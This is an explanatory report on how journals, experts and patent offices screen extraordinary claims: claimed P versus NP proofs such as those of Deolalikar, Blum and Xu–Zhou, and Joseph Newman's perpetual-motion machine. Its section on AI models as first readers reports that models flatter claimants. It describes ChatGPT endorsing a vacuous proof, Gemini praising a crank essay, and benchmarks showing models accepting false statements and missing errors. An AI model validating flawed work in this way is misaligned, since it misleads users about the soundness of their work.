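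The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, while somebody who works alone cannot. Avasthi adds that rejected submissions count towards the cap, and objects that the amount of science arXiv posts now depends on how much time its volunteers have. Two papers a month is plenty for an outsider with a single claim about a famous problem, and the cap could help them if it shortens the queue.

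How an institution enforces a cap also matters. Some computer science conferences limit the number of papers per author and desk-reject the excess, meaning that they refuse those papers without sending them to reviewers. Each refusal also affects any co-authors who were within their own limits. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) treats the choice of which papers to refuse as an optimisation problem. For example, refusing one paper that two over-limit authors wrote together lowers both authors' counts. In a test on 11 years of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, the paper's method kept up to 19% more papers without letting any author exceed the limit.

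### Proofs written by AI

arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of generative AI and does not allow them to list an AI system as an author. Everybody who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, calls on journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to adopt mandatory, detailed disclosure urgently. He begins with a disclosure of his own, which lists what he used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for, such as checking facts and assembling the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text himself.

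Disclosure takes the author little effort and can help a referee decide where to look. A referee who knows that an AI system wrote the proof can start with the hardest step, where the First Proof solutions often gave too little justification. The rule excludes no sound work as long as editors do not hold the disclosure against the author, but authors will stop disclosing if editors do.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a more demanding norm, under which authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The paper's recommendations are for AI companies and draw on more than 600 survey replies from mathematicians. If a journal used the norm as an intake rule, it would exclude most of the papers that people generate without being able to read them. It would also exclude a correct proof that the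 submitter cannot follow, even if a computer had checked every step. A journal could reasonably accept that loss, but an office that screens claims for truth would be turning away good evidence.

### The *Frontiers of Computer Science* paper

Intake rules help little if the paper then goes to the wrong editors or reviewers. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science*, a Springer Nature journal, published *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* by Xu and Zhou, one of whom was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. According to its abstract, the paper proves something stronger than P ≠ NP. The editorial board included experts in complexity theory, but the ones Allender knew personally told him they had not known about the paper and had no part in handling it. Their statements do not establish who handled it or whether other specialists reviewed it.

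Allender and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams sent the editor-in-chief a comment on the paper. They identified a gap in the proof, pointed out that an algorithm Williams had published two decades earlier contradicts the main theorem, and recommended a retraction. The editor-in-chief declined because he could find no evidence of misconduct, but promised that the journal would publish an edited version of their comment. The edited version left out their closing paragraph, which called for the paper's withdrawal and an investigation by Springer. It had not appeared when Allender told the story in August 2025.

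The editor's reason sets too strict a standard for correction. Journals can also retract papers for serious honest errors, and Allender and Williams had based their case on an error in the paper. If a journal corrects only misconduct, an unsound proof by honest authors will remain published without a correction, and readers will have to find the rebuttal themselves.

Xu and Zhou replied that Williams's algorithm needs exponential memory, and that researchers leave such algorithms out of discussions of exact methods for this type of problem. This would have been a good answer to the contradiction if their theorem had covered only algorithms that use modest memory. Allender responded that the published theorem has no such restriction, and that researchers clearly do discuss Williams's algorithm, since his paper has more than 500 citations. He added that the narrower theorem would also be a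 fantastic result, but the paper does not prove it because its argument considers only algorithms that work in one particular way.

The paper reported that more than 30 experts had given highly positive feedback, and it quoted the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as calling the work "truly revolutionary". Chaitin told Allender that he had not read the paper and that the authors had quoted him out of context. The kind of letter that Mathematical Sciences Publishers requires would have prevented this misunderstanding, because the signer must state that they have read the paper and certify it as correct. Praise that a claimant has collected should count for very little unless the people quoted have confirmed it.

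A limit on attempts would not have stopped a first submission. Asking about the paper's history might have helped, since other researchers had posted a rebuttal of an earlier version in December 2023. But Theory of Computing's disclosure rule covers only reviews of earlier submissions, so it would be worth extending to any public criticism the authors know of.

The most relevant safeguard is Allender's practice as an editor. For every submission, he looked for a board member who knew the subject well enough to choose referees and judge their advice. If there was none, he considered the paper outside the journal's scope. *Frontiers of Computer Science* apparently had such board members but did not ask the ones Allender knew. The claim was in the abstract, so an assistant could have spotted it and alerted those board members. A commenter on Allender's post mentions a similar failure from 2016,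 when World Scientific published a book whose abstract announces a proof that P = NP. The commenter says that a 2012 paper he co-wrote had already disproved the result the book relies on.

Other publishers have rules for papers by their own editors. ACM requires an editor-in-chief who submits a paper to their own journal to send it to a designated associate editor, who must not be a collaborator or work at the same organisation. That person passes it to a second associate editor, who obtains the reviews and makes the decisions. The editor-in-chief does not learn the second editor's name. Combinatorial Theory, a mathematics journal, bars its handling editors and front-end managing editors from submitting papers to it. A ban like this excludes sound work by the editors, but they can easily publish elsewhere, and it doesn't affect outsiders.

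## Looking for a quick refutation: claimed proofs about P versus NP

An expert who receives a claimed proof must decide how much of it to read. Lance Fortnow is a complexity theorist who has written a book on P versus NP. In *P v NP Papers Galore* (Fortnow, 2025), he says he receives about one claimed solution a month, but seven had arrived in the previous two weeks. He usually answers each author once, but most of his colleagues ignore these emails.

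A specialist can often reject a long proof without finding its first wrong line, by showing that the same reasoning would also prove something false. At least one step of the proof must then be wrong. The Paris academicians used Nicole's tables to reject a value of π in much the same way.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Many claimed proofs that P ≠ NP are about satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. In k-SAT, each condition mentions k variables. When k is three or more, the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A proof that SAT has no fast algorithm would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

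Some close relatives of SAT are easy to solve. In 2-SAT, each condition involves only two variables, and a computer can solve the problem quickly by following the implications from one variable to the next. In XOR-SAT, each condition fixes whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. These conditions are linear equations, so a computer can solve them by eliminating one variable at a time.

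To test a proof that SAT is hard, the reader replaces SAT with XOR-SAT throughout and looks for a step that no longer works. If every step still works, the proof is wrong, because it would also show that XOR-SAT, an easy problem, is hard. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls this probably the most important check historically, and he is "pretty sure" that it has refuted every attempt he has seen.

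### Does it assume how an algorithm must work?

Fortnow sorts the failed proofs he receives into three categories. In the first, the author argues that a fast algorithm would have to search a huge space of possible solutions. The argument fails because a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. It is tempting because the obvious algorithms do search that space.

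Allender gives the precedent of linear programming, the problem of maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints, as when a factory plans its output. In the 1970s, researchers had decades of experience with one family of algorithms, the simplex method, and every variant they understood was very slow on some inputs. Someone could have "proved" that linear programming was hard by assuming that every algorithm must resemble the simplex method. Then Leonid Khachiyan found a fast algorithm that worked quite differently.

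### Does it get past the known barriers?

Complexity theorists have also proved three general results, known as barriers, about kinds of argument that cannot settle P versus NP.

The first, relativization, concerns arguments that treat algorithms as black boxes. An oracle is a device that answers questions of some fixed type in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal when every algorithm can use it, and another that makes them different. An argument that works equally well with any oracle therefore cannot settle the question.

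The natural proofs barrier concerns arguments that identify a property that hard problems have and easy ones lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if this property is common and a computer can recognise it reasonably efficiently, it could be used to break widely used codes. Lipton and Regan (2013) explain in *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* that, unless those codes are much weaker than cryptographers believe, a successful proof needs a property that is either very rare or extremely hard to recognise.

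Algebrization extends the first barrier, relativization, which researchers had found a way around by turning logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique still works when algorithms can consult a polynomial version of an oracle, and that no argument that still works under that condition can settle P versus NP.

To use relativization, a reader can ask the author which step of the proof would fail if every algorithm had an oracle. If no step would fail, the proof is wrong. If the author doesn't know, the proof may still be right, but the reader has good reason to stop reading until the author finds out.

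### Can the algorithm solve a public challenge?

A claim that P = NP usually comes with an algorithm, so a reviewer can ask the author to run it. Fortnow's second category consists of algorithms that work on a small test case. He usually asks the people who send them to solve problems from SAT competitions, factor the large numbers in the RSA challenge or mine some bitcoin. These are search problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, so a practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would solve them too. The claimant runs the algorithm, and an assistant who knows no mathematics can check the result.

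This test has limits. In a comment on *In Praise Of P=NP Proofs* (Lipton, 2014), the complexity theorist Paul Beame recommended the SAT competitions. Richard Lipton replied that one algorithm they had seen was close to the limit of what anyone could test, and another needed about n^10,000 steps for an input of size n. Even for n = 2, that is far more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe. An algorithm that slow would still prove that P = NP, because the definition of P allows any fixed power of n. Failing a challenge therefore refutes only a claim of practical speed. An algorithm that passes might still be slow on other inputs, so its success wouldn't prove that P = NP, but it would be an excellent reason to read the paper.

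A reader can sometimes refute a claimed proof by counting the steps in its algorithm. In the comments under Fortnow's post, an author asked for feedback on a claimed proof, and another reader noticed that the algorithm looped through every number up to c − 1, where c was part of the input. A computer stores c in binary, so a value of c with only 300 binary digits could require about 2^300 passes through the loop.

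### Deolalikar's manuscript, August 2010

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, privately circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages claiming that P ≠ NP. Two bloggers made it public on 7 August, against his wishes. Regan started reading the next evening and noticed a possible flaw within about forty minutes. He suspected that the argument covered only a class of problems smaller than P, and he was largely right.

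By Monday, readers had raised objections that *Issues in the Proof that P≠NP* (Lipton, 2010) grouped under four headings. Objections in all four groups questioned Deolalikar's deduction that if P = NP, a fast algorithm of one specific kind must exist.

Deolalikar argued that problems in P have solution sets with a simple structure, whereas the solutions of random k-SAT instances form complicated clusters. He relied on a theorem that Neil Immerman had helped to establish, which characterises P using formulas of logic. On 12 August Lipton published a letter in which Immerman pointed out that Deolalikar had misused the theorem. *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) reports that, because of this misuse, the proof was about a much weaker class than P, and that nobody had disputed this.

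The clusters caused a separate problem, because XOR-SAT has them too. Ryan Williams then showed that even within SAT, the shape of the solution set cannot be what makes a formula hard. Any formula with a solution can be changed by swapping each variable that is true in that solution with its negation throughout the formula. Setting every variable to false solves the new formula, so an algorithm can easily solve all formulas made this way. But the new solution set is a mirror image of the old one, with the same clusters and distances, so Deolalikar's argument would have implied that these easy formulas are hard.

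On 14 August Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, identified what he considered the fundamental mistake. Deolalikar's key property could mean two things, depending on whether one could introduce extra variables and then ignore them, and the proof needed both meanings at once. Tao thought Deolalikar would probably have found this himself if he had written down a precise definition. The logician Alasdair Urquhart made a similar complaint in *P NP buzz*, a message to a mailing list. He wrote that a crucial proposition had no proof and that it wasn't the community's job to work out what Deolalikar might have meant.

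The first serious doubt took less than an hour, and the main refutation took a week. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* reports that a dozen or so top researchers abandoned their other projects for that week. At 40 hours each, they spent about 480 hours, as much time as six of the full reviews in the worked example. Aaronson points out that such an effort would not be possible several times a year.

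Deolalikar promised to address the objections in a journal version. A year later, a reader commenting on Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (2011) complained that Deolalikar still refused to circulate the corrected manuscript. To close such a case, an office could adopt Tao's questions from the discussion, which Lipton quotes in *Deolalikar Responds to Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010). Tao asked whether the proof works after minor changes, whether it works after major changes, and whether the general strategy could ever prove anything of this kind. The author has a reason to revise if only the first answer is "no", but repairs are pointless if all three are.

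### Blum's paper, August 2017

Norbert Blum, an established complexity theorist, posted a claimed proof that P ≠ NP on 11 August 2017. He had once held the record for a result of the kind he was trying to prove. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, calls the paper lucid and says it passed many of the most obvious checks.

The proof concerned circuits, which compute an answer by passing true and false values through simple gates. Any fast algorithm can be converted into small circuits, so showing that an NP problem has no small circuits would prove that P ≠ NP. In the 1980s, Razborov and others showed that some problems need very large *monotone* circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Blum claimed to extend their methods to circuits that also have NOT gates.

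Specialists already knew that this could not work in general. One obstacle is perfect matching, the problem of pairing off everybody in a group when only some pairs are acceptable. It needs very large monotone circuits, but small circuits can solve it if they use NOT gates, so a method that ignored the difference would lead to the false conclusion that an easy problem is hard. Blum explained why his argument avoided this obstacle, but he did not address a function that Éva Tardos had constructed. All the known monotone methods work on that function, even though it has a fast algorithm. If Blum's proof were right, it would also prove that no such algorithm exists.

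This showed that the paper contained a mistake but not where the mistake was. An anonymous reader, posting as "idolvon" and "vloodin", then analysed the proof of Blum's Theorem 6, and several experts told Aaronson that this reader had found the faulty part. By about 18 August, a week after Blum posted the paper, experts agreed that the proof could not be repaired. Blum withdrew the paper before the end of the month and acknowledged that it was wrong.

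Somebody called "vloodin" had also contributed to the discussion of Deolalikar's claimed proof. Lipton and Regan followed the comments closely without knowing who vloodin was. A refutation is often easy to confirm once somebody has found it, whoever they are, so an office could accept refutations from outsiders as well as claims.

### A theorem against an algorithm, 2025

The claimed proof that *Frontiers of Computer Science* published in 2025 had an even simpler problem. Its main theorem ruled out an algorithm that already existed. Xu and Zhou considered problems with n variables, each of which can take d values, and constraints that each involve k variables. Trying every combination takes about d^n steps. Their theorem says that for certain instances, no algorithm can solve the problem in d^(cn) steps for any constant c below 1. They claimed this even for k = 2, but Williams's algorithm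 solves that case in about d^(0.8n) steps.

Williams's algorithm divides the variables into three equal groups, each with d^(n/3) possible assignments of values. It draws a point for each assignment and joins two points from different groups if their assignments together break no constraint. Because each constraint involves only two variables, any three points that are all joined to each other form a complete solution. The algorithm now has to find a triangle in a network of roughly N = d^(n/3) points. Checking every possible triangle would take about N^3 steps, which is d^n again, but fast matrix multiplication can find a triangle in about N^2.37 steps, or roughly d^(0.79n).

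With 30 variables and 10 values each, this reduces the number of steps from 10^30 to less than 10^24. The running time still grows exponentially, so the algorithm has no bearing on whether P = NP, but it contradicts the theorem.

Allender and Williams also found the mistake in the proof. Xu and Zhou (2025), in *SAT requires exhaustive search*, write that the only current exact algorithms for such problems use divide and conquer. They assume that every possible algorithm must work similarly, breaking a problem with n variables into problems with n − 1. Williams's algorithm does not do this. Allender and Williams (2025) call the assumption unwarranted in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, which the journal published that September.

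Correcting the record took far longer than finding the mistake. Xu and Zhou had posted the first version as a preprint in February 2023. Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2023) identified the same flaw that December in *Evaluating the Claims of "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, 15 months before the journal received the paper. The journal accepted the paper within ten and a half weeks, and Allender made his and Williams's objections public about eleven weeks later.

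Quick refutations can also be wrong. In the comments on Allender's post, Dániel Marx proposed a low-memory algorithm that seemed to contradict the theorem even more simply. Another reader pointed out, and Marx agreed, that his calculation worked only if d stayed fixed, whereas in the paper d grows with n. An office should therefore let claimants answer a refutation at least once before closing the case.

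### Signs about the argument and signs about the author

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions, *The P-versus-NP page*, which had 116 entries by 2016. The first 39, dated from 1986 to June 2007, consist of 18 claims that P = NP, 17 that P ≠ NP and 4 others, such as an argument that the question is undecidable. Whatever the true answer, at least 17 of the 35 claims that P = NP or P ≠ NP are wrong. Woeginger found only one paper on the list that experts had thoroughly checked and accepted, and it rules out one approach to the problem without settling it.

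His notes also show that refutations come slowly when few people are looking. Readers took about 16 months to find a hole in an algorithm that Charles Sauerbier posted in May 2002, and a full refutation of Sergey Gubin's October 2006 paper appeared 18 months later. Experts check claims faster when they become famous, as in the week they spent on Deolalikar and Blum. The notes also show that some mistakes recur. In 2005 Raju Renjit Grover claimed that all algorithms for a certain problem were of one type and that all algorithms of that type were slow, which is essentially Xu and Zhou's mistake.

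Aaronson wrote his eight warning signs after the Deolalikar affair to help people decide whether a claimed proof is worth reading. The table lists shortened versions, with a judgement of how each could disadvantage an outsider who has a sound proof.

| Warning sign | Concerns | Cost to a sound outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for 2-SAT or XOR-SAT | Argument | Low, if the author has time to answer |
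| The proof takes no account of the known techniques for fast algorithms | Argument | Low if a reader checks, high if the author must |
| The paper proves no weaker results along the way | Argument | Moderate, since a new method might skip them |
| The proof does not include known results as special cases | Argument | Moderate, since finding the connection takes expertise |
| The paper lacks the usual lemmas, theorems and proofs | Presentation | Moderate, but the author can rewrite it |
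| No clear overview explains how the proof overcomes earlier obstacles | Presentation | Moderate, but the author can add one |
| The proof depends on subtle points of descriptive complexity, which describes problems in logic | Field | The same for everyone who works in this field |
| The author philosophises about the achievement and thanks people profusely | Author | High, since tone has no bearing on correctness |

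The first sign is by far the strongest, because a proof that really works for XOR-SAT is certainly wrong. The third is weaker than it looks, because a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove. Wiles, for example, reached Fermat's Last Theorem by proving part of a much broader conjecture. The computer scientist Albert Atserias objected that the sign about descriptive complexity was unfair to the field. Aaronson agreed and compared it to profiling airport passengers, but he still thought it was informative in combination with other signs.

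Aaronson advises readers not to consider the author's credentials, partly because doing so has led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics. Judging by appearances would also have failed with Deolalikar's and Blum's papers, which were each refuted by a test of the argument. Deolalikar's paper was long, used familiar notation and came from a respectable researcher, which helped it attract a week of expert attention. Blum's was well written, and his record was excellent.

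A similar distinction applies to Fortnow's third category, papers that claim to settle P versus NP by giving it a new philosophical or physical interpretation. Fortnow rejects them because the question is mathematical. When a commenter suggested counting any use of physics as a ninth warning sign, Aaronson declined, because physicists have made many conjectures about random k-SAT that mathematicians later proved. An assistant searching for physics terms could not tell a paper that uses such results from one that offers only an analogy.

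Even a test of the argument can be unfair to outsiders if they have to run it themselves. A commenter on Lipton's post noted that some checklists expect authors to know obscure results about special types of circuits. A reader who knows the field can instead try XOR-SAT on anyone's proof, so the author has to answer only one specific objection.

### Lipton and Regan's case for reading failed proofs

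Lipton, writing for himself and Regan, gives three reasons to look at these attempts, one of which is that the proof could be correct. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer, published a proof of an important theorem in number theory, and few people believed it. Harold Stark proved the theorem in the 1960s, then reread Heegner's proof and found it essentially the same as his own, apart from minor, easily fixed errors.

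A wrong proof may also contain an interesting idea or lead somebody else to new mathematics. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart claimed that P = NP because he could express an NP-complete problem as a linear program of manageable size. In response, Mihalis Yannakakis proved that any such program with the kind of symmetry Swart used must be exponentially large, so later readers could reject any symmetric version of Swart's approach without looking for the mistake. Yannakakis's paper is the only accepted one on Woeginger's list, and it started a new area of research.

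Lipton and Regan attach three conditions. The author should be able to explain briefly what the new idea is and how it gets past the barriers. Someone who claims that P = NP should state the algorithm and estimate its running time. The paper should also connect with neighbouring problems and derive some lesser results. Regan suggested one such result to Deolalikar in 2010, and Lipton (2010) wrote in *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* that it would have been a major breakthrough in itself. An author could address all three conditions on one page, and an office could require that page without asking for a degree or a sponsor.

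An anonymous complexity theorist objected in the comments on Lipton's post that outsiders had made major contributions in two or three cases, while thousands of their papers had led to nothing. This person had started getting phone calls from claimants and complained that the post would encourage more. Beame said that about three quarters of the claimants he had patiently answered kept their delusions, often for years. Both sides can be right, because the cases of Heegner and Swart show that V, the value of finding something worthwhile, is not zero, but not that it outweighs the time needed to read thousands of papers. Requiring a one-page summary and running a few quick tests would keep most of the benefit, and a single office address would spare researchers the phone calls.

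### AI models as first readers

Fortnow suggests that authors give their paper to an AI system with the prompt "Give me a critical review of this paper". He says that if they can't convince the AI, they are unlikely to convince him. This takes almost no effort, and the author can do it in private. But convincing an AI may not mean much. In a comment on the same post, a claimant with more than 100,000 words of material reported that ChatGPT had found no logical errors and considered the work worthy of peer review, and that a computer had checked the proof. Another reader opened the file and found that the main theorem was just the statement "True".

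*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, offers a more careful self-check for people who think they have made a breakthrough with an AI model's help. They should ask a leading model they haven't discussed the idea with, on a new account or with its memory switched off, and decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer. The suggested prompt asks for errors and for the probabilities of several hypotheses about the project. It doesn't reveal that the work is the user's own, because models often respond to that with validation. If the verdict is bad, the user should not take it back to the original model, which may explain the criticism away. A second step, running an experiment that could disprove the idea, doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics.

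One reader tried the prompt on a draft essay they had written about ageing, which they called crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as scientifically valid "to a very large extent" and called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty, and described it as popular science. One essay is little evidence, but the tone of the verdict clearly depended on the model.

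Larger tests in 2025 found both flattery and missed errors. *BrokenMath* gave models competition problems altered so that the statement to be proved was false. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known serious errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about 21% of these errors, and only about 6% of the errors it reported were among the known ones. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so these figures don't show how accurate they are, but an office could run the same two tests on any model it planned to use.

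Models can also make the same mistakes as the claimants. A commenter on Fortnow's post asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how many logic gates a circuit needs to look for many different patterns in a network. Gemini's argument was that each pattern would need its own set of gates, which overlooks ways of sharing work between patterns, although its answer included the caveat that the argument was weaker when patterns overlapped heavily. Another commenter, under Allender's post, reported that Gemini and ChatGPT both classified an NP-hard problem as being in P, and suspected that the error came from a widely discussed but incorrect preprint.

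An office would therefore learn more by asking a model for a specific objection than by asking whether a paper is right. The model could replace SAT with XOR-SAT in the proof and report the first step that fails, or look for a published algorithm that contradicts the main theorem. A specialist could check an answer like "Williams's algorithm solves this case in d^(0.8n) steps" in minutes. If the model finds an objection, the author should see it and have a chance to reply. If it finds none, the paper should go on to the next check, but the result shouldn't count in its favor.

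## Asking for a working demonstration: patent offices and perpetual motion

Fortnow asks people who claim that P = NP to factor a large number. Similarly, a patent office can ask an inventor for a machine that does what the application describes. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) required models of most inventions until 1880. Today it ordinarily requires one only for perpetual-motion machines. The US Navy also asked some inventors for models in wartime.

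### How a US examiner challenges an invention

Section 101 of the US patent statute allows patents only on useful inventions, which excludes those that do not work. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* require examiners to start by presuming that the applicant's statement of what the invention does is true, so they cannot begin by asking for proof. An examiner who doubts the statement must show that someone skilled in the field would more likely than not disbelieve it, and should cite documents where possible.

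The burden then shifts to the applicant, who can narrow the claims, argue back or send evidence, such as an expert's declaration. The examiner must answer every substantive point and may keep the rejection only if the whole record still supports it. Examiners may not start by assuming that an invention is incredible, and past failures to cure a disease don't by themselves justify doubting a new treatment. The Paris Academy, by contrast, relied heavily on its seventy years of experience with false solutions.

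The legal standard for usefulness is low. A device that works crudely or only part of the time still meets it, and one credible use is enough even if the applicant also lists absurd ones. Examiners should not make applicants delete inaccurate statements about usefulness that the patent doesn't depend on.

The USPTO treats perpetual-motion applications more harshly in two ways. First, examiners may address the perpetual-motion issue alone instead of examining the whole application, though they should still cite the best earlier work readily available. Kramer (1988), in *In Re Newman*, traces this shortcut to a 1903 decision. Second, examiners may expect a model. According to the USPTO's *Disclosure*, when an examiner doubts that other kinds of devices work, applicants can normally choose how to prove it. A practitioner's account, IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011), says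 that the office will not examine a perpetual-motion application at all without a working prototype.

Section 112 separately requires the application to teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention. A perpetual-motion machine fails both sections. The treatise chapter *Inoperability* points out that nobody can logically describe how to use something that does not work. Other inventions pass section 101 but fail section 112. For example, a drug may credibly treat a disease, but its description may leave out so much that other chemists would need undue experimentation to use it.

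Neither section requires inventors to understand why their inventions work. Kramer mentions a patent case in which the inventor of a paper-coating process did not know the science behind it. This rule helps outsiders, who may have found a real effect and explained it badly. The USPTO also tells examiners to avoid personal remarks and to draft suitable claims themselves if they find something patentable in an application from an inventor without a lawyer.

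### Britain and the European Patent Office

The UK Intellectual Property Office and the European Patent Office (EPO) reach a similar result through a different requirement, that an invention must be capable of industrial application. Under both offices' guidance, an invention fails this requirement if it operates in a way clearly contrary to well-established physical laws, and both offices give the perpetual-motion machine as an example.

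The EPO's guidelines also distinguish between claims about what a machine does and claims about its structure. If the inventor claims that the machine produces more energy than it consumes, the examiner can object that it has no industrial application and that the patent application does not teach anyone how to achieve the result. If the inventor claims only an arrangement of magnets and coils, only the second objection applies, because a factory could make the arrangement.

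British examiners have to be more careful when an applicant disputes the physics. BlackLight Power, an American company, based patent applications on its theory that hydrogen atoms can fall below what physicists consider their lowest energy state. The UK office refused them because it judged the theory to be probably false. In 2008 the High Court ruled that the office should instead have asked whether the theory had a reasonable prospect of turning out to be true after a full trial with expert evidence. Under this test, an unlikely theory can survive the office's first examination.

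### Joseph Newman's energy machine

In August 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a US patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". *Newman v. Quigg*, a 1988 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes several versions of the machine. In each, batteries drove a heavy magnet that turned inside or beside a coil of copper wire. The largest coil weighed 9,200 pounds. Newman believed the machine released "gyroscopic" particles from matter and converted some of its mass into energy. Such a conversion would not have broken the first law of thermodynamics, because mass is a form of energy, but he had no evidence that it happened.

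An examiner rejected the application twice under section 112, and the patent office's appeal board agreed in November 1982. The board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor from Newman's drawings. It denied only that the motor could put out more energy than it took in, because such a motor could run forever on part of its own output. Newman demonstrated a model at the hearing, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), but the board's decision did not mention the demonstration.

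Newman sued in January 1983. The judge appointed William Schuyler, a former head of the patent office, as special master to examine the evidence on the court's behalf. Newman's side had reports of tests at universities and elsewhere that seemed to show the machine producing more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The patent office had an affidavit from an employee of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, saying this was impossible. Kramer adds that a NASA physicist who had first volunteered to help the patent office came to believe that the machine's efficiency was well above 100%.

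Schuyler reported in September 1984 that the evidence for Newman's result was "overwhelming" and that "there is no contradictory factual evidence". He found nothing to support Newman's theory but concluded that Newman should get the patent if he met the other legal requirements.

Schuyler was right that the affidavit was an opinion and not a measurement of the machine, but he gave too little weight to the enormous number of measurements behind the laws of thermodynamics. The base rate of success for machines like Newman's is so close to zero that a few favourable tests are much more likely to come from faulty measurements than from a new source of energy.

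The judge held that some of Schuyler's findings were clearly erroneous and sent the application to a second examiner. In November 1984 the examiner rejected it and ordered Newman to submit working models for the Bureau to test. The examiner wanted disinterested parties to repeat the earlier tests, noting that people with a stake in the device had done them, according to *In re Newman* (1985). Newman refused, and the examiner declared the application abandoned. The appeal court ruled that this declaration could not end the lawsuit.

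### Who set the test conditions

In June 1985 the patent office requested the machine again, this time under the ordinary court rules that let each side inspect the other's evidence. The request's terms were one-sided, and the trial judge changed only some of them. He cut the testing period to thirty days and allowed Newman one more observer at any final tests, but he also let the Bureau disable the machine without warning. Newman appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in *In re Newman* (1986), upheld the test but rejected some of its conditions.

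| Condition | Patent office's request, June 1985 | After the appeal of January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the Bureau | At least seven months | Thirty days, later extended; the report came after five months |
| Test plan | Only the patent office would see it in advance | Both sides saw it in advance |
| Newman's observers | Newman and his lawyer, but no expert | Newman could also bring expert help |
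| Dismantling | Allowed after reasonable notice | Allowed only with Newman's consent |

The appeal court was also concerned about the Bureau's objectivity. Kramer reports that one Bureau spokesman had criticised the machine to the press before any test, and that another employee had criticised it in an affidavit without seeing it. The judges still let the Bureau test the machine, with safeguards. They barred the Bureau from taking it apart to see how it worked, because measuring the output would be enough to show whether it did.

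That argument has a gap, because a hidden battery could produce the result Newman claimed. Kramer opposes dismantling only if the court and the patent office are satisfied that the machine contains no concealed source of power. The patent office told the court, reasonably, that the Bureau would first measure the intact machine and take it apart only if it seemed to work. An office could write that sequence into the terms before testing and let the claimant's expert watch the dismantling.

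### What the Bureau measured

One machine arrived on 24 January 1986. Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, asked for operating instructions and where to measure the output. Newman's lawyer sent an excerpt from Newman's self-published book, in which Roger Hastings, a physicist who supported Newman, described connecting a 75-watt fluorescent tube across the coil. The tube had lit to "perhaps 10% of full brightness", and Hastings inferred that the machine produced several watts from less than one watt of input. Hebner concluded that he should measure across the coil.

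In February Newman came to the laboratory, connected a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries, grounded the machine to a wall outlet and started it. Hebner asked him directly where to measure the output, and the lawyer advised him not to answer. In March the Bureau published its test plan, which showed the measuring points and the grounding. Newman raised no objection.

Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, explain why ordinary instruments could get the answer wrong. A rotating switch connected and disconnected the batteries 24 times per turn, so the current came in short pulses, with peaks up to about ten times the effective average. Many meters misread such a signal. The team therefore measured the power from the batteries with two kinds of wattmeter and used three methods to measure the power that the machine delivered to a resistor. They defined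 efficiency as

efficiency = output power / input power

Newman's claim required an efficiency above 100%. In one comparison the team measured 7.7 watts going in and 4.2 coming out, an efficiency of about 55%. Across all the voltages and resistors they tried, the uncorrected figures ranged from 27% to 77%. The highest came from a method that overstated efficiency by about ten percentage points, so they corrected it to 67%, give or take 6 points. Even at the top of that range, the machine lost more than a quarter of the power it took in.

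The team also looked for mistakes that could have hidden a gain. To confirm that the batteries were supplying power rather than receiving it, they stopped power from flowing into the machine and connected a resistor, which can only consume power. The current flowed in the same direction as before. They also applied known signals to the whole measuring system, and the instruments agreed to within 1%.

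Short spikes in the current disturbed the meters, so the team filtered them out of the main input readings and measured the power at frequencies above 8,000 hertz separately. This high-frequency power came to less than 3% of the power at lower frequencies. This was a rough check, since the reading depended on the meter's range setting, and the team did not measure how long the batteries lasted.

### Why the test settled the dispute

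At the trial in December 1986, Newman's case rested on testimony from Hastings and two engineers who had both invested with Newman. They had watched batteries run down in conventional motors, then power Newman's machine for hours, then drive the conventional motors again. Hastings suggested that the spikes were somehow recharging the batteries. The judge did not find the witnesses inherently incredible, but he called their accounts anecdotal and largely unsupported by measured data. Run-down dry batteries can recover some charge at rest, which may explain part of what the witnesses saw.

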